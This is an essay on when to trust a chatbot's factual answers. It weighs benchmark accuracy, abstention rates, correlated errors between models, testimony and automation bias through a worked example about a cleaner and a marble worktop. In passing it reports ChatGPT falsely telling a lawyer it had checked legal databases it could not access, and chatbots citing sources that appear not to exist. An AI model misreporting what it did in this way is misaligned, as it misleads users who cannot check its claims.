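Models improved greatly in the following year. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of questions right. Its score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong, and it declines or only partly answers the other 9%. The improvement is larger than these figures suggest, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Of the model's answers that are clearly right or wrong, about 87% are right. If that figure applied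 to the tenant's question, he would still need to check before cleaning the worktop, where his threshold is 95%, but not before cleaning the coaster, where it is 50%. His question may well be easier than the ones on the test, though chatbots don't always fail on the questions people find hard.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate," which is the share of the questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% therefore does not mean that 4% of its answers are wrong. Suppose a model with a 4% rate gets 60 out of 100 questions right. It gives a wrong answer to 4% of the other 40, or 1.6 questions, so about 97% of its answers are right, as good as the tenant's textbook. If it gets only 5 right, it gives a wrong answer to 3.8 of the other 95, and only about 57% of its answers are right. LFM3-1.7B,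 a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, presumably because it declines most questions.

A model that declines the questions it would probably get wrong is still valuable to someone who can't check its answers. Like Ben with his two piles, it separates the answers that are likely to be right from the others before the user sees them.

### Answers from memory and answers from the web

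Most of these results come from models without access to the web, but many chatbots can search it. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools such as search answered nearly every question on their test correctly. A person with an encyclopedia might do the same, since the facts are obscure but published.

Search does not make every answer reliable. *The FACTS Leaderboard* has separate sets of questions for memory and for search:

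| Model | Right from memory | Right with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different questions, so the difference between them does not show how much search helps. Even the best model got about one in six of the search questions wrong or left them unanswered. The memory column also combines wrong answers with refusals. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 declined 13% of the memory questions and answered 64.3% of the rest correctly.

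The same chatbot can resemble an encyclopedia when it looks up a published fact but be much less reliable when it answers from memory. To choose the right comparison, the tenant would at least have to notice whether the chatbot had searched.

### How Wikipedia became acceptable

Wikipedia, too, once seemed a poor substitute for an encyclopedia. In November 2004, Robert McHenry, a former editor in chief of Britannica, attacked it in an article called "The Faith-Based Encyclopedia," according to UC San Diego's *The Wikipedia vs. Britannica Debate*. He argued that the reliability of a work anyone can edit can never be guaranteed. The following year, a Wikipedia article falsely suggested that a former assistant to Robert Kennedy might have been involved in his assassination. Magnus quotes a 2006 New York Times article that asked whether anyone could judge an article credible without knowing its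 author.

Many teachers told students not to cite Wikipedia, and some banned it from research altogether. In *Trust ChatGPT as you trust Wikipedia?*, Gallagher, a writer and software engineering manager, instead recommends using Wikipedia to find good sources and then reading those. This works because articles list their sources, so a reader who doubts a statement can check where it came from. Gallagher tried the same approach with an early version of ChatGPT and found that some of the sources it listed appeared not to exist. The approach therefore failed with that chatbot, although one that searches the web can link to real pages.

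Magnus thinks people partly got over their worries about Wikipedia without resolving them, but he also credits policy changes that made it harder to add false information. For example, the San Diego timeline mentions an article that new and unregistered users could not edit because of recent vandalism. Nature's comparison may also have helped by giving people a reason to think the famous errors were exceptions.

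This history suggests that distrust of a new source can fade for good reasons, and chatbots have improved in a similar way. In a 2024 article, Magnus doubted that developers could change chatbots enough to address the concerns about them. But the best models now give far fewer wrong answers on *AA-Omniscience* than they did a year ago, which is evidence against his view, at least for short factual questions.

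The precedent is also weaker because chatbot companies make most of their changes in private, and users mainly learn about them from test scores. Wikipedia's rules, editing restrictions and past versions are public, so outsiders can judge whether a change should help. With chatbots, people could come to trust the answers more as they grow familiar with the product, whether or not it has become more accurate.

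### What Anthropic's constitution says about reliance

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its chatbot, Claude, to behave. It says that people should be able to depend on trusted sources they can't easily check, as they already do with encyclopedias, good doctors and other experts. It describes many forms of dependence on AI as healthy, but only if the source is reliable enough and people's trust responds to how reliable it is. Its example is an encyclopedia, which people have good reason to expect to be accurate.

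The second condition rules out trust that is well placed only by luck. If the tenant believes whatever a chatbot tells him, and the chatbot happens to be excellent, the beliefs he gets from it will mostly be true. But he would have believed a bad chatbot just as readily, so his trust does not depend on how reliable the chatbot is. Lee and See similarly wrote that trust should match what a system can do.

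To judge whether these conditions hold, users can look to published tests, which give some evidence of reliability, as Nature's comparison did for encyclopedias. Someone who knows that Claude Fable 5.2 scores far higher than the models of a year ago has a reason to trust it more. But the tests cover short questions with a single correct answer, so a high score is only indirect evidence that an answer about cleaning marble is right. Each score also applies to only one version of a model, and Magnus warns that developers may alter a chatbot even between major updates.

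Users who don't follow test results have little basis for judging a chatbot. Without feedback, participants in the experiment by Jones and colleagues followed bad assistants at least as readily as good ones, so their trust did not meet the second condition. Readers of an encyclopedia usually can't check it either, but reviewers, rival publishers and other readers can examine the same text and complain in public, so its reputation can suffer if its quality declines. Those people can also test a chatbot, but they never see most of its answers.

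Askell and Carlsmith accept that this kind of trust depends on more than the chatbot, and say they want Claude to help create the conditions for it. The constitution describes what Anthropic wants, and the company acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. Anthropic also earns money when people use Claude, which gives users another reason to look for evidence from outside the company.

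The passage does not specify whether trust should depend on the reliability of the model, the subject or the individual answer. Someone who trusts Claude Fable 5.2 to be right 87% of the time on hard factual questions bases that trust on the model's measured reliability but, like Ana, still can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

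## Treating the answer like the work of an unknown blogger

An editor may not have checked an unknown blogger's post, so a cautious reader starts with little trust in it and trusts it more only after finding a reason to. The tenant thinks unknown bloggers are right 70% of the time, so if he likens the chatbot to one, he starts out 70% confident in its answer. He needs to be 95% confident before he cleans the worktop, so he looks for signs that this answer is more likely to be right than most.

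A sign that an answer is right helps only if it is more common among right answers than among wrong ones. Suppose that 70 of 100 posts about cleaning products are right, and that 80% of the right posts and 20% of the wrong ones read as if a chemist wrote them. That makes 56 right posts and 6 wrong ones, so a post that reads this way is right about 90% of the time. To get from 70% to 95%, the tenant would need a sign about eight times as common among right answers as among wrong ones.

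The question is whether a chatbot's answers contain any such signs. Magnus points out that reading an answer is much like reading a claim on a random website, because the reader has no real relationship with the source and has to decide whether to believe it. He considers five methods that people use to decide. *On Trusting Wikipedia* (Magnus, 2009) set out these methods in describing how people judge personal websites, blogs and forum posts.

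### Five ways to judge a stranger's claim

People often accept a claim on the authority of its source. They believe the New York Times when it reports a famous writer's death because the paper is usually accurate about such things, and they believe a fan's account of a concert if a friend can vouch that the fan was there. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot have authority. He argues that a language model represents how people write and talk, but not the world they write about, so it produces true and false sentences in the same way. He imagines that a model trained on everything people say about chess might play a decent game, but would sometimes make an illegal move or answer with an anecdote about Bobby Fischer instead of a move.

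Readers also judge a claim by its style. Someone who can write like a physicist has usually learned some physics, so the style is evidence of knowledge. According to Magnus, this doesn't hold for chatbots, because developers train them to produce text that resembles what experts write, whether or not it is right.

Readers can judge a claim by whether it is plausible. In the 2009 paper, Magnus gives the example of a website claiming that Idaho potato farmers arranged the death of Princess Diana, which a reader should reject even on a site they otherwise trust. This check works on chatbots too. But people also accept plausible claims when somebody sincerely asserts them and little is at stake, and Magnus thinks this fails with chatbots because they do not distinguish their guesses from their assertions.

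His example is the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label from the philosophy of science that appears in only a handful of papers, including three of his own. ChatGPT once attributed the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knows only the name can see that this is wrong, because it doesn't include Popper or Lewis. On other occasions, ChatGPT credited people named James, Rudner and Douglas, so a reader couldn't have used the name to spot any mistake.

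The same example is Magnus's main evidence against testing a source on topics the reader already knows, a method he calls calibration (not in the sense of matching confidence to accuracy). A reader who knows some physics can check those parts of a physics blog and, if they are right, believe the rest. With a human writer, it would be a coincidence if the writer's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the thesis directly, it said it had no information. When he first asked about inductive risk, a related and much-discussed topic, the answer could be quite good, but ChatGPT then produced several paragraphs about the thesis that were often terrible. A reader who knew about inductive risk and tested ChatGPT on it would have come to trust it just before it gave those bad answers about the thesis.

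Finally, people compare several sources, which Magnus calls sampling. If a doctor makes a careless mistake, a second opinion will probably reveal it. Magnus thinks that consulting several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking one chatbot once. For example, a lawyer who was later fined for citing invented cases had asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that it had checked legal databases, which it could not access. Traditional sources would make a better sample, but Magnus asks why someone who consults them would need the chatbot.

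### Which objections depend on older chatbots

The exchanges about the thesis come from ChatGPT 3.5, and Magnus says they worked from its release in late 2022 through 2023. Newer models get many more obscure facts right. Some also decline many questions they would probably get wrong, which keeps some guesses from reaching the user, although it isn't the same as labeling a guess. A chatbot with a search tool can also look for a court case instead of only generating a statement that it did.

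The premise that chatbots have a model only of discourse is disputed. Magnus himself describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model only on records of games of Othello, a board game, and found strong evidence that it represented the board internally. He replies that a chatbot's training text also includes the history of the game and essays on Shakespeare's play, so any model of the board is only a small part of its model of discourse, and other associations can disrupt it. This reply concedes a lot, because if a language model can represent a board at all, experiments are needed to find out how well it represents other things and how easily irrelevant associations disrupt those representations.

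A source may not need a model of the world to have authority. In 2009, Magnus attributed readers' belief in the New York Times to its record of accuracy, and said that they seldom need to know anything about the reporter. A chatbot could also have a good record, but Magnus objects that a single accuracy figure for chatbots would make no sense, because accuracy varies with the chatbot, the topic, the wording and the date. Newer tests partly meet this objection by reporting results for each model, and often for each subject, but they don't show how much a user's wording matters.

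His point about style applies to older and newer models alike. In the example of the 100 posts, style was useful because few of the wrong ones read like a chemist's work. If a chatbot writes every answer like a chemist, the 70 right answers and the 30 wrong ones have the same style, and each answer still has a 70% chance of being right. If the chatbot improved until 95 answers in 100 were right, most well-written answers would be right, but good writing would still not help the tenant find the five wrong ones.

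Recent evidence supports him. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 737 legal questions to answer in their own words, without web access. Language models, including one of the 15, then scored how directly each answer addressed the question and how well its facts matched an answer written by legal experts. Models that answered more directly tended to be less correct, with a correlation of −0.46. Qwen2.5 72B scored highest for directness, at 0.82 out of 1, but only 0.34 for correctness, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.79 and 0.45. In a subset of the answers, only about half of the laws and rulings the models cited were correct. Directness is only one part of style, and the correlation compares models with each other, not a single model's good and bad answers. But a layperson who judged these models by how well they seemed to answer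 the question would often have preferred the less correct one.

Style can also convey knowledge. An essay quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that an expert's choice of words reflects sensitivities that even the expert may be unaware of, and that a language model's prose usually reflects the subject less closely. If so, another expert might still judge a chatbot by its wording, but the tenant could not.

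Judging by content probably becomes less useful as chatbots improve. Magnus noticed in 2009 that Wikipedia's editors remove ridiculous claims first, so the false claims that remain are plausible. Training may have a similar effect on chatbots. A current model is less likely to put Karl Popper in place of Rudner, so its users see fewer obvious errors that could warn them.

Testing on known topics fails in his example partly because the test is too easy. Thousands of pages discuss inductive risk, but hardly any discuss the thesis. A fairer test would use a fact about as obscure as the one the reader wants to know. However, a reader new to a subject may not know any obscure facts about it, or be able to tell which ones are obscure.

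Wikipedia's history is a reason not to conclude too much from this. Magnus argued in 2009 that all five methods were to some extent harder to use on Wikipedia, yet Nature's experts had found only about one more error per entry in it than in Britannica. The methods help readers tell a source's good claims from its bad ones. When they fail, the reader, like Ana, has the same confidence in every answer, but that confidence may still be high if the source is usually right.

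### When two sources agree

Sampling is the easiest of the five methods to test with numbers. Suppose the tenant has five cleaners, only one of which is safe on marble, and asks two chatbots, A and B, which one it is. Each chatbot is right 80% of the time, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the four unsafe cleaners.

If their errors are independent, both name the safe cleaner 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Both are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, but they name the same unsafe cleaner in only a quarter of these cases, or 1% of the time. They therefore agree 65% of the time, and when they do, they are right 64 times in 65. The result is very different if B sometimes repeats whatever A would answer:

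| How B answers | Both right | Same wrong answer | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of A | 64% | 1% | 98.5% |
| Repeats A half the time | 72% | 10.5% | 87% |
| Always repeats A | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Agreement is enough reason for the tenant to clean the worktop only in the first case, but the answers look the same to him in all three. Agreement also becomes more common as it becomes less informative, occurring 65% of the time in the first case, 82.5% in the second and 100% in the third.

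Disagreement between A and B is more dependable than agreement. They can disagree only when B has not repeated A, so copying makes disagreements rarer but not less meaningful. When they name different cleaners, each has only a 46% chance of being right, so the tenant has good reason to go to the stonemason.

The number of possible wrong answers also matters. The tenant originally asked whether a particular cleaner was safe, and a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. If two independent chatbots are both wrong, they must therefore agree. A shared answer is then right 64 times in 68, or 94% of the time, just short of what he needs.

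Human sources copy each other too. Magnus warned in 2009 that many websites repeat Wikipedia without saying so, and that a second doctor who relies on the same faulty test will confirm the first doctor's mistake. Chatbots can also confirm each other's mistakes without copying each other directly, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

### How often models make the same mistakes

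Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, which covered 71 models, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did accurate models from different companies. A user who picks the two best chatbots to get a second opinion may therefore get two that make similar mistakes.

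Newer models show the same pattern. Manrique and colleagues report that when models in the Colombian study got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement may come from faulty questions, which competent models may well answer in the same way. Of the ten hardest questions, two referred to a document the models had not seen, one was ambiguous, and one had an error in its answer options.

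Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often models fail on the same questions, even if their wrong answers differ. On a mixed set of questions, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 if they came from the same company and only slightly lower, 0.46, if they came from different ones, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always fail together. On a set of 330 competition mathematics problems, there were 17 that all 67 models in a larger group got wrong.

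These figures let us estimate roughly how much a second chatbot helps. Suppose again that A and B are each right 80% of the time, but their errors have a correlation of 0.46 and they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. Both are then right about 71% of the time and give the same wrong answer about 7% of the time, so a shared answer is right about 91% of the time. If they give the same wrong answer 87% of the time when both are wrong, a shared answer is right about 88% of the time. The figures come from different models and questions, so the estimate could be off by several points, but it is much closer to the case where B repeats A half the time than to the case where they are independent. Magnus slightly exaggerates when he says that several chatbots are little better than one. Going from 80% to about 90% would halve the tenant's error rate on the answers he accepts,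 but it would not be enough for the worktop.

Adding more chatbots helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine language models judging pieces of text was worth about as much as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

In the Colombian study, the most popular answer among the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who knows which model is best. But the average model was right only about 75% of the time, so a person who would otherwise pick one at random would do better to follow the majority. Shared errors are not the only reason the vote was less accurate than the best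 model, since it also included several weak models.

Asking one chatbot the same question again is usually a weaker test, though some of the students interviewed by Choi and colleagues relied on it. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed an experiment in which members of a graduate computing course put each question to a model 50 times. On hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 48% of the time. When at least 40 of the 50 answers agreed, it was right 52% of the time, so consistency was almost useless as a sign of accuracy. Consistency was more useful with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when participants had it reason step by step. Its most common answer was right 58% of the time overall and 72% of the time when at least 40 answers agreed. Both models are now old and the questions were hard, so current models may do better on everyday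 questions, but a model that has learned something false can still repeat it as consistently as something true.

### Whether anyone stands behind the answer

An unknown blogger is still a person telling readers something. Philosophers call this testimony, and some argue that a chatbot cannot give it. An article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, explains one version of the argument, the assurance theory. When someone says that it is raining, they take responsibility for the truth of the claim, which gives the listener a reason to believe it. The owner of some tulips can feel betrayed if a friend promises to water them and lets them die, but only disappointed if an automatic sprinkler fails. On this view, ChatGPT is like the sprinkler. People may sometimes be justified in relying on it, but it offers no assurance and so cannot deserve trust, which here means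 more than believing that its answers are accurate.

According to *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, readers of a chatbot's text lose the checks they have on a person's claims. A person who asserts something risks their reputation, and others can keep track of how often they are right and ask them what they meant and how they know. The essay mainly objects to people publishing a chatbot's text as if they had written it. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) argues that a machine's output can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for it, which also applies when someone asks a chatbot in private. If the maker of the cleaner put a chatbot on its website and accepted responsibility for the advice, the tenant would have someone's word to rely on.

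The obvious reply is that a reliable instrument doesn't need an author to be trusted. People believe thermometers because they are usually accurate, even though a thermometer can't promise anything. Robertson (2025) argues similarly in *AI, Trust and Reliability* that a good enough track record can make it appropriate to trust AI systems whose workings nobody can explain.

A comment on the LessWrong essay suggests where each side is right. A number that disproved a famous mathematical conjecture would be just as valuable from a chatbot as from a person, because anyone could check it. But if a chatbot produced a collection of veterans' memories of war crimes, it would be worthless, because the value of such memories depends on somebody having been there. The tenant's question is closer to the mathematical case, since whether the cleaner harms marble does not depend on who says so. Unlike the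 mathematician, though, he can't check the answer himself, so he needs evidence that the source is accurate.

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that accuracy is not enough even for an instrument. He accepts that generative AI is very likely to be right, but holds that a source gives knowledge only if it is also "safe," meaning it could not easily have been wrong. For example, someone who reads a lottery result in a respected newspaper knows that their ticket has lost, but someone who only works out the odds doesn't, even if they are almost certain. Only a few balls would have had to fall differently for it to win. Pritchard thinks trusting a chatbot is more like calculating the odds, because a chatbot is indifferent to truth and can easily produce a false answer in surprising ways. He adds that people can still gain knowledge with its help if they check what it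 says.

This may be right about knowledge, but it is less clear that it should change what the tenant does. Pritchard argues that safety matters by asking how a reader would feel if someone tore up their lottery ticket because of the odds. The checking rule already explains why that would be foolish, since looking up the result takes almost no effort and the prize is enormous. He also argues that skydivers carry a second parachute to be safe, not because the first is unlikely to open. But if each parachute failed once in 100 jumps, independently of the other, both would fail only once in 10,000, so probability also explains the second parachute.

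Safety matters more in practice if it concerns how easily an answer could change. If the chatbot would have said no to a slightly different wording of the tenant's question, its accuracy on a test with fixed wording may be a poor guide to its accuracy on his question. That gives him reason to doubt the figure he uses for *p*, but not to ignore probability.

Others reject the choice between a speaker and an instrument. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, finds neither category suitable. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI can be a source of authority without being a human expert, and that something might be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

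Responsibility affects the tenant's decision, whatever the right category is. A stonemason whose advice ruins a worktop may have to pay for it, which gives him a reason to be careful and makes a mistake less expensive for the tenant. In the checking rule, this means a higher *p* and a lower *c*. If the chatbot has no such reason to be careful, any effect on its accuracy already shows in its test results. But unless somebody has agreed to cover the damage, the tenant would have to pay for a ruined worktop and should use the full $100 for *c*.

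### What it costs to distrust every answer

Starting with too little trust doesn't cost the tenant much if he still considers the stakes. Suppose he thinks the chatbot is right 70% of the time, like an unknown blogger, but it is actually right 87% of the time, which is roughly how often Claude Fable 5.2's answers to the hard questions on *AA-Omniscience* are right. If a check costs $5, he should accept an answer unchecked when a mistake would cost less than about $38, but he does so only when it would cost less than about $17. He therefore checks unnecessarily when the possible loss is between these amounts, and each of these checks costs him, on average, less than $3 more than accepting the answer would. He still makes the right decision about the coaster and the worktop.

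Distrusting every answer equally, whatever the stakes, costs more. If someone asks 100 questions on which a mistake would cost $10 each, and 87 of the answers are right, accepting all of them costs $130, while checking all of them costs $500.

He might also ignore the chatbot altogether. Then he avoids 13 wrong answers but loses 87 right ones. If a right answer is worth *b* to him and a wrong one costs *c*, acting on the answers without checking is better than ignoring them when

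*pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as *c*/*b* < *p*/(1 − *p*).

If the chatbot is right 87% of the time, ignoring it makes sense only if a wrong answer would do the tenant more than about 6.7 times as much harm as a right one would do him good. At 97%, the threshold is about 32 times. The formula compares acting on the answer with doing nothing, but the tenant still has a stain to remove. If he ignores a chatbot that is right 87% of the time and follows an unknown blogger's advice instead, he is relying on a worse source.

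## Treating the answer like the output of a calculator or computer

Hardly anyone checks a calculator's answer to 17 times 23. If the answer looks odd, people assume they pressed the wrong key. Some participants in the survey by Cheng and colleagues compared AI to a calculator, and a user who took that comparison literally would accept a chatbot's answers in the same way. Suppose the tenant believes calculators are right 9,999 times in 10,000 and expects the same of the chatbot. If a check costs him $5, then under the checking rule he should check only when a mistake would cost more than $50,000.

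### Why a calculator deserves trust

A calculator follows a fixed procedure. It multiplies any two numbers using the same steps, and engineers can prove that those steps give the right product, so a few correct results are good evidence that others will be correct. It accepts only arithmetic problems and displays an error when one has no answer, such as division by zero. It also gives the same output each time for the same problem. This doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a faulty calculator can repeat the same wrong answer, but it lets anyone reproduce a fault and report it to the maker.

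The program behind a chatbot also runs a fixed series of calculations, but it calculates how probable each possible next word is. In Penn State's *Q&A*, S. Shyam Sundar, who studies how people respond to media and technology, gives this as the reason language models are "not known to be particularly factual." Engineers can prove that a method of multiplication gives correct answers, but nobody can prove that choosing probable words leads to true ones. Most chatbots choose partly at random among the probable words, so the same question can get different answers. Developers can remove the randomness, but rewording the question may still change the answer. Chatbots also accept almost any question, including many they have no reliable way to answer.

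Suppose the tenant asks a chatbot how much cleaner to add to five liters of water. With a calculator, he would have to get the 30 ml per liter from the bottle, and the calculator would only multiply. The chatbot supplies the 30 ml as well, and that figure could be wrong even if the multiplication is correct. This can still happen when a chatbot uses a calculator program, which makes the arithmetic dependable but leaves the chatbot to choose the numbers.

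Jones and colleagues recorded a mistake in a calculation of this kind. They asked participants which is smoother, a billiard ball or an Earth reduced to the same size. In 11 conversations, GPT-5 argued for the right answer but made a false statement in doing so, typically about the height of Mount Everest at that scale. It once gave about 0.15 mm, when the correct figure is about 0.04 mm. The researchers had set the model to reason only briefly, so it may not have performed as well as it can.

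### The machine heuristic

People who assume, without checking, that machines are more accurate, objective or secure than people are using what Sundar calls the machine heuristic. In *Machine Heuristic* (2019), Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested this by having 160 people book a flight through an online agent. Participants were more likely to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. According to Penn State, the type of agent made no difference to people who did not already believe in the superiority of machines. Sundar suggested that those who did may think machines don't gossip or have illegal plans for their data, but warned that the people who run the machines might.

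That experiment was about privacy. When people apply the heuristic to accuracy, they reason that a machine follows rules and has no emotions or interests to bias it. This is true of a calculator, but a language model learns from text that people wrote and can pick up their biases. The heuristic also has a negative version, the belief that machines can't make subtle judgments. Research on automated content moderation suggests that people who distrust other people are more likely to think well of machines.

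Researchers in Germany tested whether the positive version increases trust in chatbots that give health information. In February 2024, they asked 1,059 people to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Participants then read an explanation from either a chatbot called ChatAI or a human scientist, in otherwise equivalent words. The researchers expected people to trust the chatbot more because they would consider it more objective, but the opposite happened. On a seven-point scale, trustworthiness averaged 5.64 for the scientist and 5.11 for the chatbot. The credibility of the information averaged 5.38 when it came from the scientist and 4.96 when it came from the chatbot.

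Participants also rated the scientist as more objective, which statistically accounted for most or all of the scientist's advantage. The researchers were therefore right to connect objectivity with trust, but wrong about which source people would find more objective. But ratings of objectivity and trustworthiness were so closely related that both may mostly reflect a general good or bad impression of the source. Some participants may still have used the machine heuristic while others preferred a professor's expertise.

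### What a warning changes

If people trust a chatbot because they assume that machines are accurate, a warning might correct that assumption. The same German researchers had tested such a warning in October 2023 with 508 people, all of whom read the chatbot's explanation. About half first saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that the quality of its answers might suffer. The disclaimer had no significant effect on trust in the chatbot or belief in the information. Ratings of the chatbot's objectivity fell slightly, but by less than the minimum difference the researchers had set in advance as meaningful.

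One possible reason is that people barely noticed the disclaimer, since 55% of participants failed a question about whether they had seen one. But excluding those participants did not change the result. The researchers also suggest that the warning was too general. People's existing attitude to chatbots was much more closely connected with their trust than the disclaimer was.

More detailed warnings can lower trust. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, gave 500 people either a generic disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of language models. People who read the cards trusted AI less for health information. About two-thirds of those who saw only the disclaimer trusted it more than the average card reader did, and cards about health lowered trust further. However, the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Readers who already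 knew more about AI were more confident, while those who dislike effortful thinking were less confident.

Both kinds of warning apply to every answer, so they may reduce excessive trust in general but can't show people which answers are wrong. The information in the first sunscreen experiment was correct, so a disclaimer that made people reject it would have caused underreliance.

### Automation bias in cockpits and control rooms

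People who expect a machine to be right may not check it, even when checking is easy. Researchers know about this tendency, called automation bias, mainly from cockpits and control rooms, but it also occurs among physicians who use AI. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not alert them to it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the system without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

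Skitka had 80 students perform tasks like those of a pilot, such as following a moving target with a joystick and pressing a button when a gauge entered the red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions about six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right.

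Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They still responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without the aid. The aid prevented more mistakes than it caused, but a student who used it and also checked the gauges could have done better than either group.

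The students relied too much on the aid when it was wrong, even though they expected it to be wrong more often than it was. It announced 94% of events, but they put the figure at 81% on average. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Other research suggests that people may stop looking at the other instruments, dismiss what they see there, or look without taking it in.

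In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Adding a second crew member to watch the instruments did not help. Neither did displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction, which resembles ChatGPT's reminder to check important information. Telling students that they must verify the instructions made no clear difference. But students who learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. None of the remedies reduced the number of events that students missed.

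These students could check the aid by looking at another part of the screen, although this took some attention away from the joystick. When checking is that easy, skipping it makes sense only if the source is almost always right, and 94% accuracy isn't enough. The tenant, by contrast, has no gauge that shows whether a cleaner is safe for marble. If he accepts the chatbot's answer about the cheap coaster without going to a stonemason, he is also following a machine without checking, but his choice is sensible.

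### Answers labeled "ChatGPT" and "Computer"

A person who thinks of ChatGPT as a kind of computer should believe an answer equally whether it is attributed to ChatGPT or to a computer. Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026), in *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, asked 103 people to judge whether the answers to 30 problems were right or wrong. The researchers wrote all the answers but labeled half "ChatGPT" and half "Computer." They paired each problem with a similar one and decided at random which set got which label.

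Ten of the problems were simple sums with correct answers, such as adding three apples and four apples. The other 20 were trick questions, in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost €1.10 together, and the bat costs €1 more than the ball. The ball costs €0.05, but many people think it costs €0.10, which would make the bat €1.10 and the total €1.20. Ten of the trick questions came with the right answer and ten with the tempting wrong one.

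Overall, participants accepted 68.0% of the answers labeled "ChatGPT" and 63.4% of those labeled "Computer." The results for each kind of answer were:

| Kind of answer | Accepted as ChatGPT's | Accepted as a computer's |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum, right answer | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| Trick question, right answer | 51.1% | 47.4% |
| Trick question, wrong answer | 54.2% | 50.3% |

The label made a clear difference only for the simple sums. The differences for the trick questions were small enough to be due to chance. Participants also could not tell right answers from wrong ones on the trick questions. Under both labels, they accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, and about 48.5% of their judgments were correct, roughly what they would have achieved by guessing.

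The experiment is evidence of a source cue, because a name changed how often people accepted answers. It doesn't show whether the name made their judgment better or worse. Participants got more of the sums right under the "ChatGPT" label, but every answer they were shown was correct, so anyone who accepted more answers scored higher. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have scored 100%. To test whether the label made people less careful with sums, the researchers would have had to include some wrong answers.

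It is also unclear which label had the effect. In an earlier test, 35 other people judged the same problems without labels and accepted all the sums, so "Computer" may have made people more doubtful, rather than "ChatGPT" making them more trusting. People who think of computers as reliable calculators should not doubt that three and four make seven, so some of the participants who rejected sums may have been inattentive or suspected a trick. When Fabio and colleagues left out the nine people who had rejected two or more sums, the overall difference was still 3.9 percentage points, down from 4.6.

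The researchers found no connection between people's general trust in AI and how much the label affected them, but they could easily have missed one because their measure of each person's response to the label was very unreliable.

### How people react when a machine makes a mistake

People can also trust machines less than they should. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people became less willing to use an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make errors, as Fabio and colleagues report. Psychologists call this reluctance "algorithm aversion" and the opposite, a preference for a machine's advice over a person's, "algorithm appreciation".

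The calculator comparison may help explain why one mistake reduces trust so much. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a calculator works. Suppose also that a working calculator is wrong once in 10,000 times and a broken one is wrong half the time. After a single wrong answer, the chance that the calculator works falls from 99% to about 2%, so its owner should throw it away. But a chatbot that is right 87% of the time gives about one wrong answer in eight even when it is working normally, so a user who knows this learns little from one mistake. A user who expected it to be as accurate as a calculator should lower that expectation, but would be wrong to conclude that the chatbot is useless.

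Jones and colleagues compared how people react to mistakes by AI and by humans. In their fourth experiment, the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant, and people saw the right answer after each of the five conversations. In the last one, the advisor always argued against the person's first answer. These are the shares of participants who changed their minds:

| Advisor's record on the first four questions | GPT-5 | Human advisor |
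|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 90% | 51% |
| Right half the time | 55% | 45% |

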